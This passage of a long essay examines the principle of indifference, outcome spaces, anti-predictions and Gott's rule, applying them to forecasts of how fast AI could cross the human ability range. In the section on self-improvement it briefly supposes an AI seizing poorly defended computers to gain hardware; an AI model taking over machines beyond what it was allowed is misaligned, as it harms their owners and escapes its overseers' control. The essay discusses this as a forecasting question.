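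Jaynes admitted that he couldn't see how to apply his method to a similar puzzle about wine and water. A mixture is at least half wine, and the task is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. An even spread over the share of wine gives 1/2, while an even spread over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the puzzle leaves so much unstated that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries.

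### Explanatory priority

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that forecasters spread belief evenly over the possibilities at the most basic level of explanation. If facts of one kind explain facts of another, forecasters would give equal probabilities to the possibilities for the explaining facts. Huemer counts causes as more basic than effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than wholes.

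For example, suppose someone draws a marble that could be red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Treating the lamp's two states as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while treating the three colours as equally likely gives 1/3. Huemer's rule gives 1/3, because the marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on.

The rule can also settle cases with continuous quantities. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles, and the trip takes between one and two hours. The chance that it took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread belief evenly over time, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speed. Sue's speed causes the trip's duration, so Huemer's answer is 2/3. For a job done at a constant speed, the same reasoning would favour the bottom row of the table of waiting times, which gives a 90% chance of completion within ten years.

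Huemer applies the rule to the cubes in a blog post, *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*. The number of molecules in a cube determines its size and is almost exactly proportional to its volume, so his answer is 1/8. A reader objected in the comments that the manufacturer's intention is more basic than the number of molecules, and that the manufacturer has to measure the edges to be sure of making a cube, which favours 1/2.

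This objection has force because Huemer's criteria conflict here. Molecules are parts of the cube, but the machine's settings come earlier and cause the cube to have that many molecules. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, also finds it unclear how the rule applies to the factory, and suggests that the rule may help in only some cases.

Huemer acknowledges that people may not know what the most basic level is. A chemist might spread belief evenly over arrangements of atoms. If the chemist then learned that atoms have parts, the rule would require spreading belief evenly over arrangements of the parts instead. Forecasters who know little about a subject often won't know its most basic level.

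### Simplicity

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed favouring hypotheses with short descriptions, where a hypothesis is a program that produces data when run on a fixed general-purpose computer. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents the resulting prior as indifference combined with a choice of representation. The forecaster is indifferent between strings of code, as though fair coin tosses had chosen every bit. A particular 10-bit program then has probability $2^{-10}$ and a particular 13-bit program $2^{-13}$, so the shorter one is eight times as probable.

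Solomonoff's prior depends much less than a uniform one on how the outcomes are described. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that an even spread over a continuous quantity stops being even after a change such as squaring. With Solomonoff's prior, an instruction to square a number adds only a few bits to a program, and each bit changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of two, so the probabilities stay the same up to a fixed factor. That factor becomes negligible with a lot of data, but it matters when a forecaster has hardly any, because ten extra bits change the weight about a thousandfold.

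The choice of computer or language raises a similar problem. Schwarz notes that any theory can be a single letter long in a language invented for the purpose. He thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, but doesn't know how to define it. He says it is "completely unclear" what simplicity implies for the cube factory. A program could pick a length and calculate the volume, or pick a volume and calculate the length. Both programs are short, and which is shorter depends on the computer's basic instructions.

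### The mechanism that generates the outcomes

Drory's criticism of the straw experiment suggests the more direct approach of finding out how the outcomes come about. If a machine cuts wire to a random length and builds each cube's frame from it, the forecaster should spread belief over length. If it pours a random amount of molten metal into an adjustable mould, volume is the better choice.

This approach works best when the details of the mechanism hardly matter. The mathematician Henri Poincaré explained why red and black are equally likely on a roulette wheel with alternating colours. A slightly harder push changes the result from red to black, and a push slightly harder than that changes it back. Almost any smooth distribution of push strengths therefore gives the two colours nearly equal chances, so the forecaster needn't know the croupier's habits.

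Jaynes made a similar point about the straws. Any other pattern of chords would have to differ between circles in slightly different places, and a thrower who can't reliably hit a given circle is unlikely to have the skill to produce that difference. Drory is right that the answer of 1/2 is specific to a particular procedure, but that procedure gives the same answer for a wide range of throwers.

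The cube factory has no such protection. A worker who tends to leave the valve open for a long time will make large cubes, so the worker's habits directly affect the sizes. A forecaster who knows that the machine pours metal still has to decide how to spread belief over the possible amounts.

A forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism could spread belief over several. Equal weights on length and volume give a probability of 5/16, halfway between 1/2 and 1/8. Adding a mechanism that selects the area of a face, with equal weights again, changes this to 7/24. This approach is sensible, but it needs a list of mechanisms, and the principle of indifference doesn't determine which ones belong on it.

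### Ranges instead of single numbers

None of these rules solves the cube factory problem in a way that both sides of the dispute would have to accept. Some philosophers conclude that a forecaster in this position shouldn't assign a single probability.

In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), John Norton keeps the principle of indifference but gives up the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. He argues that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be either true or false. "The side is at most 1 cm", "the side is more than 1 cm" and "the volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre" therefore all get the same value. This isn't a contradiction, because the values don't have to add up to 1, but they also can't serve as odds for a bet.

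The philosopher James Joyce represents weak evidence by a set of probability distributions. In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), he considers a coin, black on one side and grey on the other, whose bias could be anything. If someone spreads their belief evenly over the possible biases, they must consider every number of black results from 0 to 100 equally likely in a hundred tosses. They must then give fewer than 17 black results a probability of 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce thinks that someone who knows nothing about the coin is not justified in holding such an exact opinion.

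For the cubes, a forecaster who allows both length and volume would give a probability range from 1/8 to 1/2. This range reflects the disagreement but leaves some decisions open. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the side is at most half the maximum is a good buy if the probability is 1/2 and a bad one if it is 1/8.

The forecaster also has to decide which distributions to include. If every positive power of the side is allowed, the range covers everything between 0 and 1. Such a wide range can prevent learning. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 moves a range of 10% to 90% up to 50% to about 99%. But the same evidence leaves the full range between 0 and 1 unchanged, because some of the starting probabilities are so close to 0 that they remain close to 0 after the update. Joyce's approach therefore needs some limit on which distributions are reasonable, and choosing that limit raises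 many of the same questions as choosing an outcome space.

### White's reply and the problem of dilation

Roger White defended assigning single probabilities in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). He argued that puzzles like the cube factory refute certain judgements about symmetry but leave the principle of indifference intact.

To see why, divide the possible volumes into eight equal bands. A side of at most half the maximum puts the cube in the lowest band, and a longer side puts it in one of the other seven. Suppose the evidence supports the shorter and longer sides equally, and also supports each of the eight bands equally. Then it supports the claim that the volume is in the second band exactly as well as the claim that it is in any of the top seven, which can't be right because the second band is only one of those seven. The contradiction arises before anyone has assigned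 a probability, so at least one of the claims of equal support must be false.

This defends the principle well but gives forecasters little help in using it, because they still have to find out which claim of equal support is false.

White argues against ranges with a coin example. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, you are 50% confident that the coin will land heads. It lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true.

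If $x$ is a probability for the claim before the toss, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{the claim faces up}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}x}{\frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}(1-x)} = x$$

If your range for the claim was 10% to 90%, your probability for heads therefore widens from exactly 50% to the same range, which is called dilation. The same would have happened if the denial had faced up, since the formula then gives $1 - x$. So you know before looking that either result will make your probability for heads much less precise, even though you know the coin is fair. White finds this absurd and concludes that you should stay at 50% for heads, and so should have been 50% confident of the claim from the start.

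Joyce accepts dilation. Before the toss, the only relevant thing you know is the chance of heads. Afterwards, you also know that the coin landed heads if and only if a certain claim is true, and you have very little evidence about that claim. On this view, it is reasonable for your belief about heads to become as vague as your belief about the claim.

The cube factory also shows the limits of White's argument. If you have no idea whether a cube's side is at most half the maximum, the coin argument gives that claim a probability of 1/2. If you also have no idea whether its *volume* is at most half the maximum, that claim gets 1/2 too. Half the maximum volume corresponds to a side of 79% of the maximum, so together these leave no probability for cubes with sides between 50% and 79% of the maximum. White can reply that you must have some reason to favour at least one of these claims or its negation.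 But you can't tell from the coin argument which one, so it can't replace the choice of an outcome space.

### Choosing a space in practice

Even without a general rule, some ways of dividing up the outcomes are clearly better than others. One test is to divide the outcomes further and see whether the answer changes. Huemer's paper compares two ways to find the chance that a playing card in a stranger's pocket is the four of clubs. Treating all 52 cards in the pack as equally likely gives 1/52. Treating a three, a four and anything else as equally likely, and then a four as equally likely to be a club or not, gives 1/6.

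The list "three, four or something else" is unstable. If you replace "something else" with the other eleven ranks, the chance of a four falls from 1/3 to 1/13. By contrast, if you divide each of the 52 cards according to which way up it is in the pocket, the chance of the four of clubs stays at 1/52. This test needs some judgement, since dividing only the four of clubs would change its probability too. The divisions should reflect differences that could affect how the outcome comes about, and should apply to every outcome that has them.

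Considering what would cause an event can also help a forecaster choose between priors for its date in the next thousand years. A uniform prior over dates suits a date drawn from a drum with one ticket for each year. A log-uniform prior is more suitable if the wait depends on the size of a task and the forecaster can't tell whether it will take years, decades or centuries. A uniform prior over speed suits a task of known size and a worker who is as likely to work at one speed as another. A forecaster who can't tell which of these descriptions fits best has good reason to report how much the answer depends on the choice.

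The choice of outcomes also affects whether the forecaster can learn from experience. Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If we start by treating every pattern of black and white ravens as equally likely, those 100 are no evidence about the other 900. The next raven is still as likely to be white as black, and the chance that the rest are all black is $2^{-900}$.

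Huemer spreads belief evenly over the underlying chance that produces each outcome. After $n$ results of one kind and none of the other, the probability that the next one will be the same is then

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After 98 such results, it is 99%. Smithson objects that this assumes the chance stays fixed. A hypothesis on which the chance drops to zero right after the last observation would fit the data equally well. The objection is logically correct, so a forecaster who treats the chance as stable is making an assumption about the world and should be ready to defend it.

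Some conclusions hold across different outcome spaces. A cube with a side of at most 1% of the maximum is unlikely whether the prior is uniform over length (a probability of 1%) or over volume (one in a million). But a log-uniform prior with a smallest side of 0.1% of the maximum would raise the probability to 33%. If the maximum is 10 cm, that prior gives a one-in-three chance of a cube no more than 1 mm wide, which most people know enough about factories to doubt.

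## When is a startling claim only an anti-prediction?

An anti-prediction denies a narrow possibility, but how narrow a possibility is depends on the outcome space. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky explains that people misjudge this because they focus on the small part of the space that human experience covers, which makes that part seem to fill most of it. Denying that part therefore sounds bold, even when the speaker's probabilities are close to a maximum-entropy prior. The lottery player who gave himself even odds of winning made the same mistake about a single ticket.

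### Aliens with human bodies

Many aliens in television science fiction walk upright on two legs and have two arms, five fingers on each hand, and eyes where human eyes are. Yudkowsky argues that "Real aliens won't look like humans" excludes only a tiny region of the possible body plans, even though it sounds like a claim about alien anatomy from someone who has never seen an alien.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the human body has ten such features, each with one equally likely alternative. If the features vary independently, the probability that an alien matches humans on all ten is 1 in 1,024. The real number of alternatives is surely larger, which lowers the probability, but some features probably go together, which raises it.

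The conclusion that aliens are unlikely to look like humans rests on evidence as well as on counting possibilities. Most animals on Earth don't look like humans, even though they share a planet and distant ancestors with us. Television aliens often do look like humans because human actors usually play them, so a viewer who applied the same anti-prediction to next week's episode would often be wrong.

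### Aliens with a sense of humour

Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about minds: "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor". This sounds to a human listener as if the speaker has added an unusual defect to a normal mind, because every mind the listener knows has some sense of humour. Yudkowsky says the claim only places the alien's mind outside a narrow region of possible mind designs.

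It is harder to show that this region is narrow. One reader of the post objected that defining a space with an axis for each mental trait doesn't show which combinations of traits can exist. The choice of axes also affects how common a trait appears to be. If one axis is "has humour or doesn't" and both values get equal weight, half of all minds have humour. To make humour rare, the forecaster has to count designs in finer detail and then justify giving each design equal weight.

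The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments. Useful traits may arise repeatedly in different minds, and if some traits are common, humans probably have a good portion of them. His example was rhyme, which makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, even though it may look like a human quirk.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million possible traits each occur in one evolved mind in 10,000, and another 50 each occur in half of all evolved minds. A typical mind then has about 100 of the rare traits and 25 of the common ones. Common traits make up about 1 in 20,000 of the full list, but 1 in 5 of the traits in a typical mind. If humans are typical, an alien would have about a 10% chance of sharing a randomly chosen human trait. The anti-prediction would still probably be right, but it would deserve much less confidence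 than if the trait had been picked from the full list.

One reply to Shulman was that there are almost certainly many other ways for minds to solve the problems that humour solves. Another was to question how a mind that doesn't live in groups would benefit from humour at all. These are good replies, but they are arguments about what humour does and how minds evolve, so they no longer rely on ignorance.

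### How fast could an AI pass through the human range?

The post's main example comes from Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everything else far behind. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM", and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades.

Could an AI go from below human ability to above it in less than a week? Yudkowsky answered that a week is about $10^{49}$ Planck times. The Planck time, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, is a natural unit in physics and far shorter than anything people can measure. He saw nothing special about where human timescales fall on a scale that runs in powers of ten from the Planck time to the age of the universe.

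He then counted in steps of a processor that performs 2 billion of them each second, one after another. An AI that "FOOMs" at all, he argued, will probably need either fewer than $10^{15}$ steps or more than $10^{19}$, because the region between them isn't a wide target. In ordinary units, the limits of that region are

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2 \times 10^9} = 5 \times 10^5 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ days}, \qquad \frac{10^{19}}{2 \times 10^9} = 5 \times 10^9 \text{ seconds} \approx 160 \text{ years}$$

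The age of the universe is about $10^{61}$ Planck times. A log-uniform prior over the whole scale therefore gives the band from 6 days to 160 years a probability of 4/61, or about 7%. Almost every project a person could start and see finished falls inside or below that band. A three-week takeoff also falls inside it, although Yudkowsky's definition would count that as fast.

So far the argument is only against the band between a week and a century, so an AI could still be extremely slow. Yudkowsky therefore added that a faster AI would overtake any AI that needed more than a century. This makes "less than a week" the likely answer, but it assumes that there will be other AIs and that one of them will be faster.

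Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offered it to show how a nearly maximum-entropy prior can sound futuristic. The argument is still worth checking, because others like it are common and its weak point is easy to miss.

### Changing the limits

The 7% depends on where the scale begins and ends. The following table keeps the log-uniform prior and changes only the limits.

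| Shortest and longest possible time | Under 6 days | 6 days to 160 years | Over 160 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| One processor step to age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| One second to 1 million years | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | 31% | 58% | 12% |

In the top row, more than half of the probability is on times shorter than one processor step. No AI running on that processor could improve in so short a time, so a forecaster who knows the processor's speed should exclude these outcomes. This exclusion alone doubles the band's share to 15%.

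With limits of one hour and 1,000 years, the band becomes more likely than not. If we also discard the slow cases, as Yudkowsky did, the chance of a takeoff in under six days is 92% with the limits in the top row and 35% with those in the bottom row. The startling claim can therefore be very likely or probably false, depending on the limits we choose.

The bottom row is no better justified than the others. Someone who expects a takeoff within minutes would fairly object that a minimum of one hour rules it out by assumption.

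The choice of scale also matters. A uniform prior over takeoff times from one hour to 1,000 years gives the band a probability of only 16%, so takeoff again probably falls outside it. But nearly all of the remaining 84% is for takeoffs that last more than 160 years, and a takeoff in under six days gets about 0.002%.

### How long AI has taken so far

Past cases can at least show which limits have matched what happened. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. In 1957 a program played at about a beginner's rating of 800. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902, a higher rating than any human had achieved by 2020.

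The other games took decades too. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range, finishing in 2017. Korzekwa (2020) found that AI took about 21 years to go from beating a new player at the video game StarCraft to beating a strong professional. AI crossed the human range faster in recognising objects in photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person in 2015, though the human scores came from only a handful of people.

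These durations depend on where the human range starts. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives two durations for Go programs, both within the human range. The programs took twenty years to get from losing to children playing under a heavy handicap to beating a world champion, but only six months to get there from their first win against a professional.

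All four crossings fall between 6 days and 160 years. Each result is about 8.8 times as probable under the narrower prior, which runs from one hour to 1,000 years, as under the wider prior, which starts at the Planck time. Four independent results would therefore favour the narrower prior by nearly 6,000 to 1. The real ratio is smaller, because the same hardware improvements helped with all four tasks. Anyone who picks the narrower prior today has also already seen how long such projects take. Even so, the record is strong evidence against using the wider prior for how long a *field* takes to cross the human range.

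More recent crossings have been shorter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts scored 65% on its graduate-level science questions in their own fields, and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the experts. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, with 28 of 42 points, and the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35.

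AI has now surpassed the best humans in programming contests. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in one division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. In 2026, an OpenAI system entered the other division, solved all five problems and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). At that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, the system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) scored 535.4 against 498.27 for the top human.

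Contests like these cover only the upper end of human ability. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* covers more of the range by placing people and models on one scale of technical and scientific tests. It estimates that the best models passed average people in December 2022 and experts in May 2025, and projects that they will pass the top human performers around October 2027. Going from average to top human performance would then take almost five years.

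The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates the skills and finds no single crossing date. By August 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, but experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. A year is about 60 times the band's lower limit, so the recent cases remain well inside the band.

One kind of crossing has been much faster. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself. Starting from random moves, AlphaZero took four hours to overtake the leading chess program, which was already far stronger than any human. It took less than two hours to overtake the best program in shogi (Japanese chess), and eight hours to overtake the version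 of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion at Go.

AlphaZero crossed the human range in hours, while the field of computer chess took half a century. Yudkowsky's example concerns a single AI, so AlphaZero is the closer comparison in that respect. But AlphaZero didn't redesign itself. People wrote its learning algorithm and supplied more than 5,000 specialised chips, and chess allowed it to play millions of practice games with clear results. AlphaZero shows that a training run can be very short, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could do the work of its own designers.

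### Does self-improvement avoid the human timescale?

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gives a less naive argument for a fast takeoff. He compares a self-improving AI to a bond whose owner reinvests the interest. Improvements help produce further improvements, so progress should either peter out or accelerate rapidly. Smooth progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considers unlikely.

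A simple model helps to check this. Let $y$ be the AI's ability, starting at 1, and let

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m \, y^k$$

Here $m$ is the initial rate of improvement and $k$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If $k$ is 0, there is no feedback. If $k$ is 1, ability grows like compound interest. If $k$ is above 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. With an initial rate of 10% a year, a tenfold rise in ability takes 90 years for $k = 0$, 43 years for $k = 1/2$, 23 years for $k = 1$ and 9 years for $k = 2$.

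All these times are inside the band, including the one for runaway growth. If the initial rate is 10% an *hour*, the same four rises take 90, 43, 23 and 9 hours, all below the band. In this model, the initial rate matters far more than the exact value of $k$. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that $m$ can take any value, so a gradual takeoff does not require a special value, and the forecaster needs to estimate $m$.

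Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave a reason to expect AI to improve at a human rate at first. He argued that humans will do all the work of improving the AI until it becomes very intelligent, possibly for many years. Even after that, the AI will depend for a time on the human economy, for example to build parts. On this argument, a known process favours the human timescale, so it is not just an arbitrary part of a scale that begins at the Planck time.

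Yudkowsky's best answer is that the rate could jump. An AI that is improving slowly might take over poorly defended computers, or rent many, and suddenly have thousands of times as much hardware. He also expected a sharp change once an AI understands AI theory well enough to do the research itself. The model above doesn't include such jumps, so it can't rule them out. But anyone who relies on them has a specific theory of how AI will develop, and has to defend it with evidence about hardware and research.

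Yudkowsky also said that the process was too irregular to predict mathematically. Goetz asked whether that was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen" instead of calling a gradual takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is hard, but astronomers can still estimate the size of the "keyhole" it must pass through to hit Earth.

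The reply is correct about asteroids. Astronomers can use measurements and the laws of motion to spread probability over an asteroid's possible paths and calculate how much of it falls on the keyhole. Nobody has a comparable way to spread probability over the possible courses of AI development, so a forecaster can't tell whether the keyhole is small.

### Possible and inevitable

Goetz also complained that when commenters said outcomes other than FOOM were possible, Yudkowsky kept answering that FOOM was possible, and seemed to imply that this proved it inevitable. Goetz allowed that the answers might be meant for Hanson, who had not, as far as Goetz could recall, given FOOM a probability above 5%. An argument that FOOM is possible is relevant to someone who thinks it nearly impossible, but has little force against someone who already gives it a 30% chance.

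When an anti-prediction shows that many outcomes lie outside a band, a forecaster can mistake each outcome for a separate argument for a fast takeoff. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* also offers three short arguments for one: computers might do the research that improves computers, a small change in brain design made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees, and an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky notes that a fast takeoff could happen even if only one of these arguments were right.

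This is an advantage, but its size depends on the probabilities. If each of three independent arguments has a 30% chance of describing what will happen, there is a 66% chance that at least one does. If each has a 5% chance, the figure is 14%. Showing that each outcome is possible doesn't establish which of these numbers is closer. The three arguments also aren't fully independent, because they all depend on more computing power or a better design continuing to produce gains.

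### A test for anti-predictions

Anyone who defends a startling claim as a mere anti-prediction should be able to do four things:

1. Name the outcome space and the weights on it.
2. Justify them without using the conclusion.
3. Change the limits and the scale within reason, and show that the denied outcome stays unlikely.
4. Show that no known process favours the narrow outcome.

"You won't win the lottery" is clearly an anti-prediction. The space of possibilities is the list of combinations, the way the machine draws numbers justifies giving them equal weight, and no known process favours the player's ticket. If the player had bribed the person who runs the machine, the last condition would fail, even though the list of combinations would be the same.

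The requirement to justify the space independently is stricter than it looks. Yudkowsky started the scale at the Planck time on the grounds that nothing is special about human timescales. But if humans set the pace of AI development, human timescales are special, so this reason assumes part of what the argument is supposed to show. A sceptic who starts the scale at one hour, on the grounds that nothing faster is realistic, likewise assumes part of the opposite conclusion.

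Knowing what process produces an outcome can justify expecting it to fall in a narrow range, even when the space of possibilities is enormous. For example, a log-uniform prior over temperatures from that of deep space, about 3 degrees above absolute zero, to that of the Sun's centre, about 15 million degrees, gives a stranger's living room about a 0.2% chance of being between 15 and 25 °C. Yet most living rooms are probably in that interval, because people heat and cool their homes to stay comfortable. "The room is not between 15 and 25 °C" would therefore be a terrible forecast, even though the same claim would be a good anti-prediction about a temperature drawn at random from that prior.

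A claim that fails the test may still be true, but it needs the same support as any other prediction. A prediction of takeoff in under a week needs evidence that an AI's rate of improvement will stop depending on the human work that sets it at the start. Goetz's reason for expecting a human pace weakens as AI systems do more of that work themselves.

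## Does knowing little mean expecting little to change?

Some forecasters distrust both long lists of possibilities and elaborate theories, so they treat continuity as the neutral forecast and think anyone who predicts radical change needs special proof. This default works well for most questions about next week, but it is harder to apply to the next century because the forecast then depends on which part of the present the forecaster expects to continue.

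### The present as a default

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended continuity in a 2023 interview with Yudkowsky, saying he was sceptical of reasoning from first principles that leads to wild conclusions. Yudkowsky asked whether everything in the solar system would then end up in a random configuration. Patel answered that it could also stay as it is, and that anyone who expects something very different must have "ironclad reasons".

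Yudkowsky replied that everything Patel thinks of as normal takes up a tiny part of the universe's 13.8-billion-year history. The roughly 10,000 years since farming began are less than a millionth of that time. Life has also changed a great deal in the past 20,000 years. Someone who grew up a thousand years ago and then saw the present would probably find the case for continuity less persuasive than Patel does.

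Patel objected that this argument proves too much. A theologian who predicts the rapture could also point out how wild history has been, but the rapture would be much wilder than that history. Yudkowsky said that the rapture violates the laws of physics, then asked whether, in the very long run, the world will still be full of things that copy themselves, as living things do, or of intelligent things that design other intelligent things. Patel accepted the second. Yudkowsky pointed out that Patel's scepticism about the rapture would rule this out too. Patel called that a really good point, but said it left open how and when the change would happen.

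The age of the universe is a good reason to think that present conditions won't last forever, but it gives little reason to expect them to end in ten years rather than ten thousand. Patel expected any given vision of the future to be wrong and denied that past upheavals make one particular upheaval likely, but he did not predict that everything would stay the same.

Patel also pointed out that there are still spruce trees after hundreds of thousands of years of intelligent humans. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent beings make strange choices only once they have strange options, and that humans have had few of those so far. Today's spruce trees are about as probable on his view as on Patel's, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is a fair reply, but the theologian could make it too, since nobody expects to see the effects of the rapture before it happens.

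Even a forecaster who accepts the default has to decide what "no change" means. Patel mentioned a future in which the economy keeps growing at about 2% a year. The growth rate would stay the same, but after a century the economy would be seven times as large.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to use something's age to forecast how long it will last. As Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations and no reason to think his visit came at a special moment in the Wall's history. He therefore saw a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime.

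At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life has passed, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three-quarters has passed, so its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

More generally, let $r$ be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed. The future is then $(1-r)/r$ times as long as the past. If $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then for any multiple $Y$,

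$$P(\text{future} \geq Y \times \text{past}) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

For 95% confidence, Gott leaves out the first and last fortieth of the lifetime. The future is then between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the rule gives our species a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott first published this result in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The principle is named after Copernicus, who showed that the Earth has no privileged place at the centre of the universe, and Gott extends the idea from places to moments in time. He notes that the result fits other species, since mammal species last 2 million years on average, *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million, and the Neanderthals lasted 300,000.

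The rule looks like a precise version of the continuity default, since it predicts a long future for anything with a long past. But the present contains both old and new things:

| What might end | Approximate age in years | Chance that it ends within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 1% |
| Rapid economic growth | 250 | 29% |
| Human spaceflight | 65 | 61% |

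A forecaster who uses this rule should be almost certain that the species will survive the century, but should expect human spaceflight to end. The 29% for economic growth covers collapse, stagnation and a change to much faster growth, and the rule gives no way to divide it among them. Under the rule, a forecast that the economy will still be growing as it does now is far more likely to fail than a forecast that humans will still be here, though both are forecasts of continuity. The choice of what to project therefore matters as much here as the choice of outcome space did for the lottery.

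### How good is the rule?

Gott tested his method on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his 1993 paper came out. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the predicted ranges. *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, which had been open for 24 days, ran for another 765 days, about 32 times as long. In a later test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper came out, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided.

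The physicist Carlton Caves points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that these successes are less impressive than they sound, because the top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it a 95% chance of lasting between about 3 and 4,800 more years. Anyone could have guessed a range that wide without a theory. Caves suggests looking instead at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long lifetimes, such as a one-in-ten chance that *Nature* would last more than another 1,107 years.

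His examples of people and machines are harder to defend. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150. If a timer that always runs for 30 minutes has been running for 20, the rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will stop within the next ten minutes, although it is certain to stop in exactly ten.

Caves identified the mistake more precisely in a sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a particular 60-year-old in the crowd has an even chance of living to 120. Gott's reasoning is correct when we don't know something's age, but then it gives no forecast in years. Once we learn the age, we should go back to what we already believed about lifetimes and rule out any shorter than that age.

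Let $S(T)$ be the probability, before any observation, that something of this kind lasts at least a time $T$. If it has already lasted for $t$, then

$$P(\text{future} \geq Y t \mid \text{age } t) = \frac{S((1+Y)\,t)}{S(t)}$$

This agrees with Gott's rule at every age only if $S(T)$ halves each time $T$ doubles. For things already in progress, that amounts to a log-uniform prior over their total lifetimes. The rule therefore assumes a prior that favours no timescale, which is why it fails for people and timers.

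In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, giving Gott odds of 2 to 1. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so the six bets together were worth an expected $3,000 to Gott. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets", and argued that the rule applies only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs were dead, and Caves would have won every bet.

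Gott had already limited his method. It doesn't work at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. He also accepts that statistics on human lifespans better predict how long a person will live. He thinks the method is most useful for something like the human race, where no such statistics exist. Caves partly agrees and calls the rule the "best bet" when a forecaster can't identify any timescale.

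It isn't clear that our species meets this condition. If a forecaster takes the 2-million-year average for mammals and assumes a constant risk, the chance of extinction in the next century is 0.005%, a tenth of what Gott's rule gives. Neither figure reflects the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years. A forecaster who knows about a new danger has information that the age of the species doesn't contain.

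### Is this the most influential century?

Gott argued that space travel, genetic engineering and computers are unlikely to put us in a special position. If a discovery guaranteed humanity a billion-year future, nearly everyone would be born after it, so a person would be very unlikely to live in the century when it was made.

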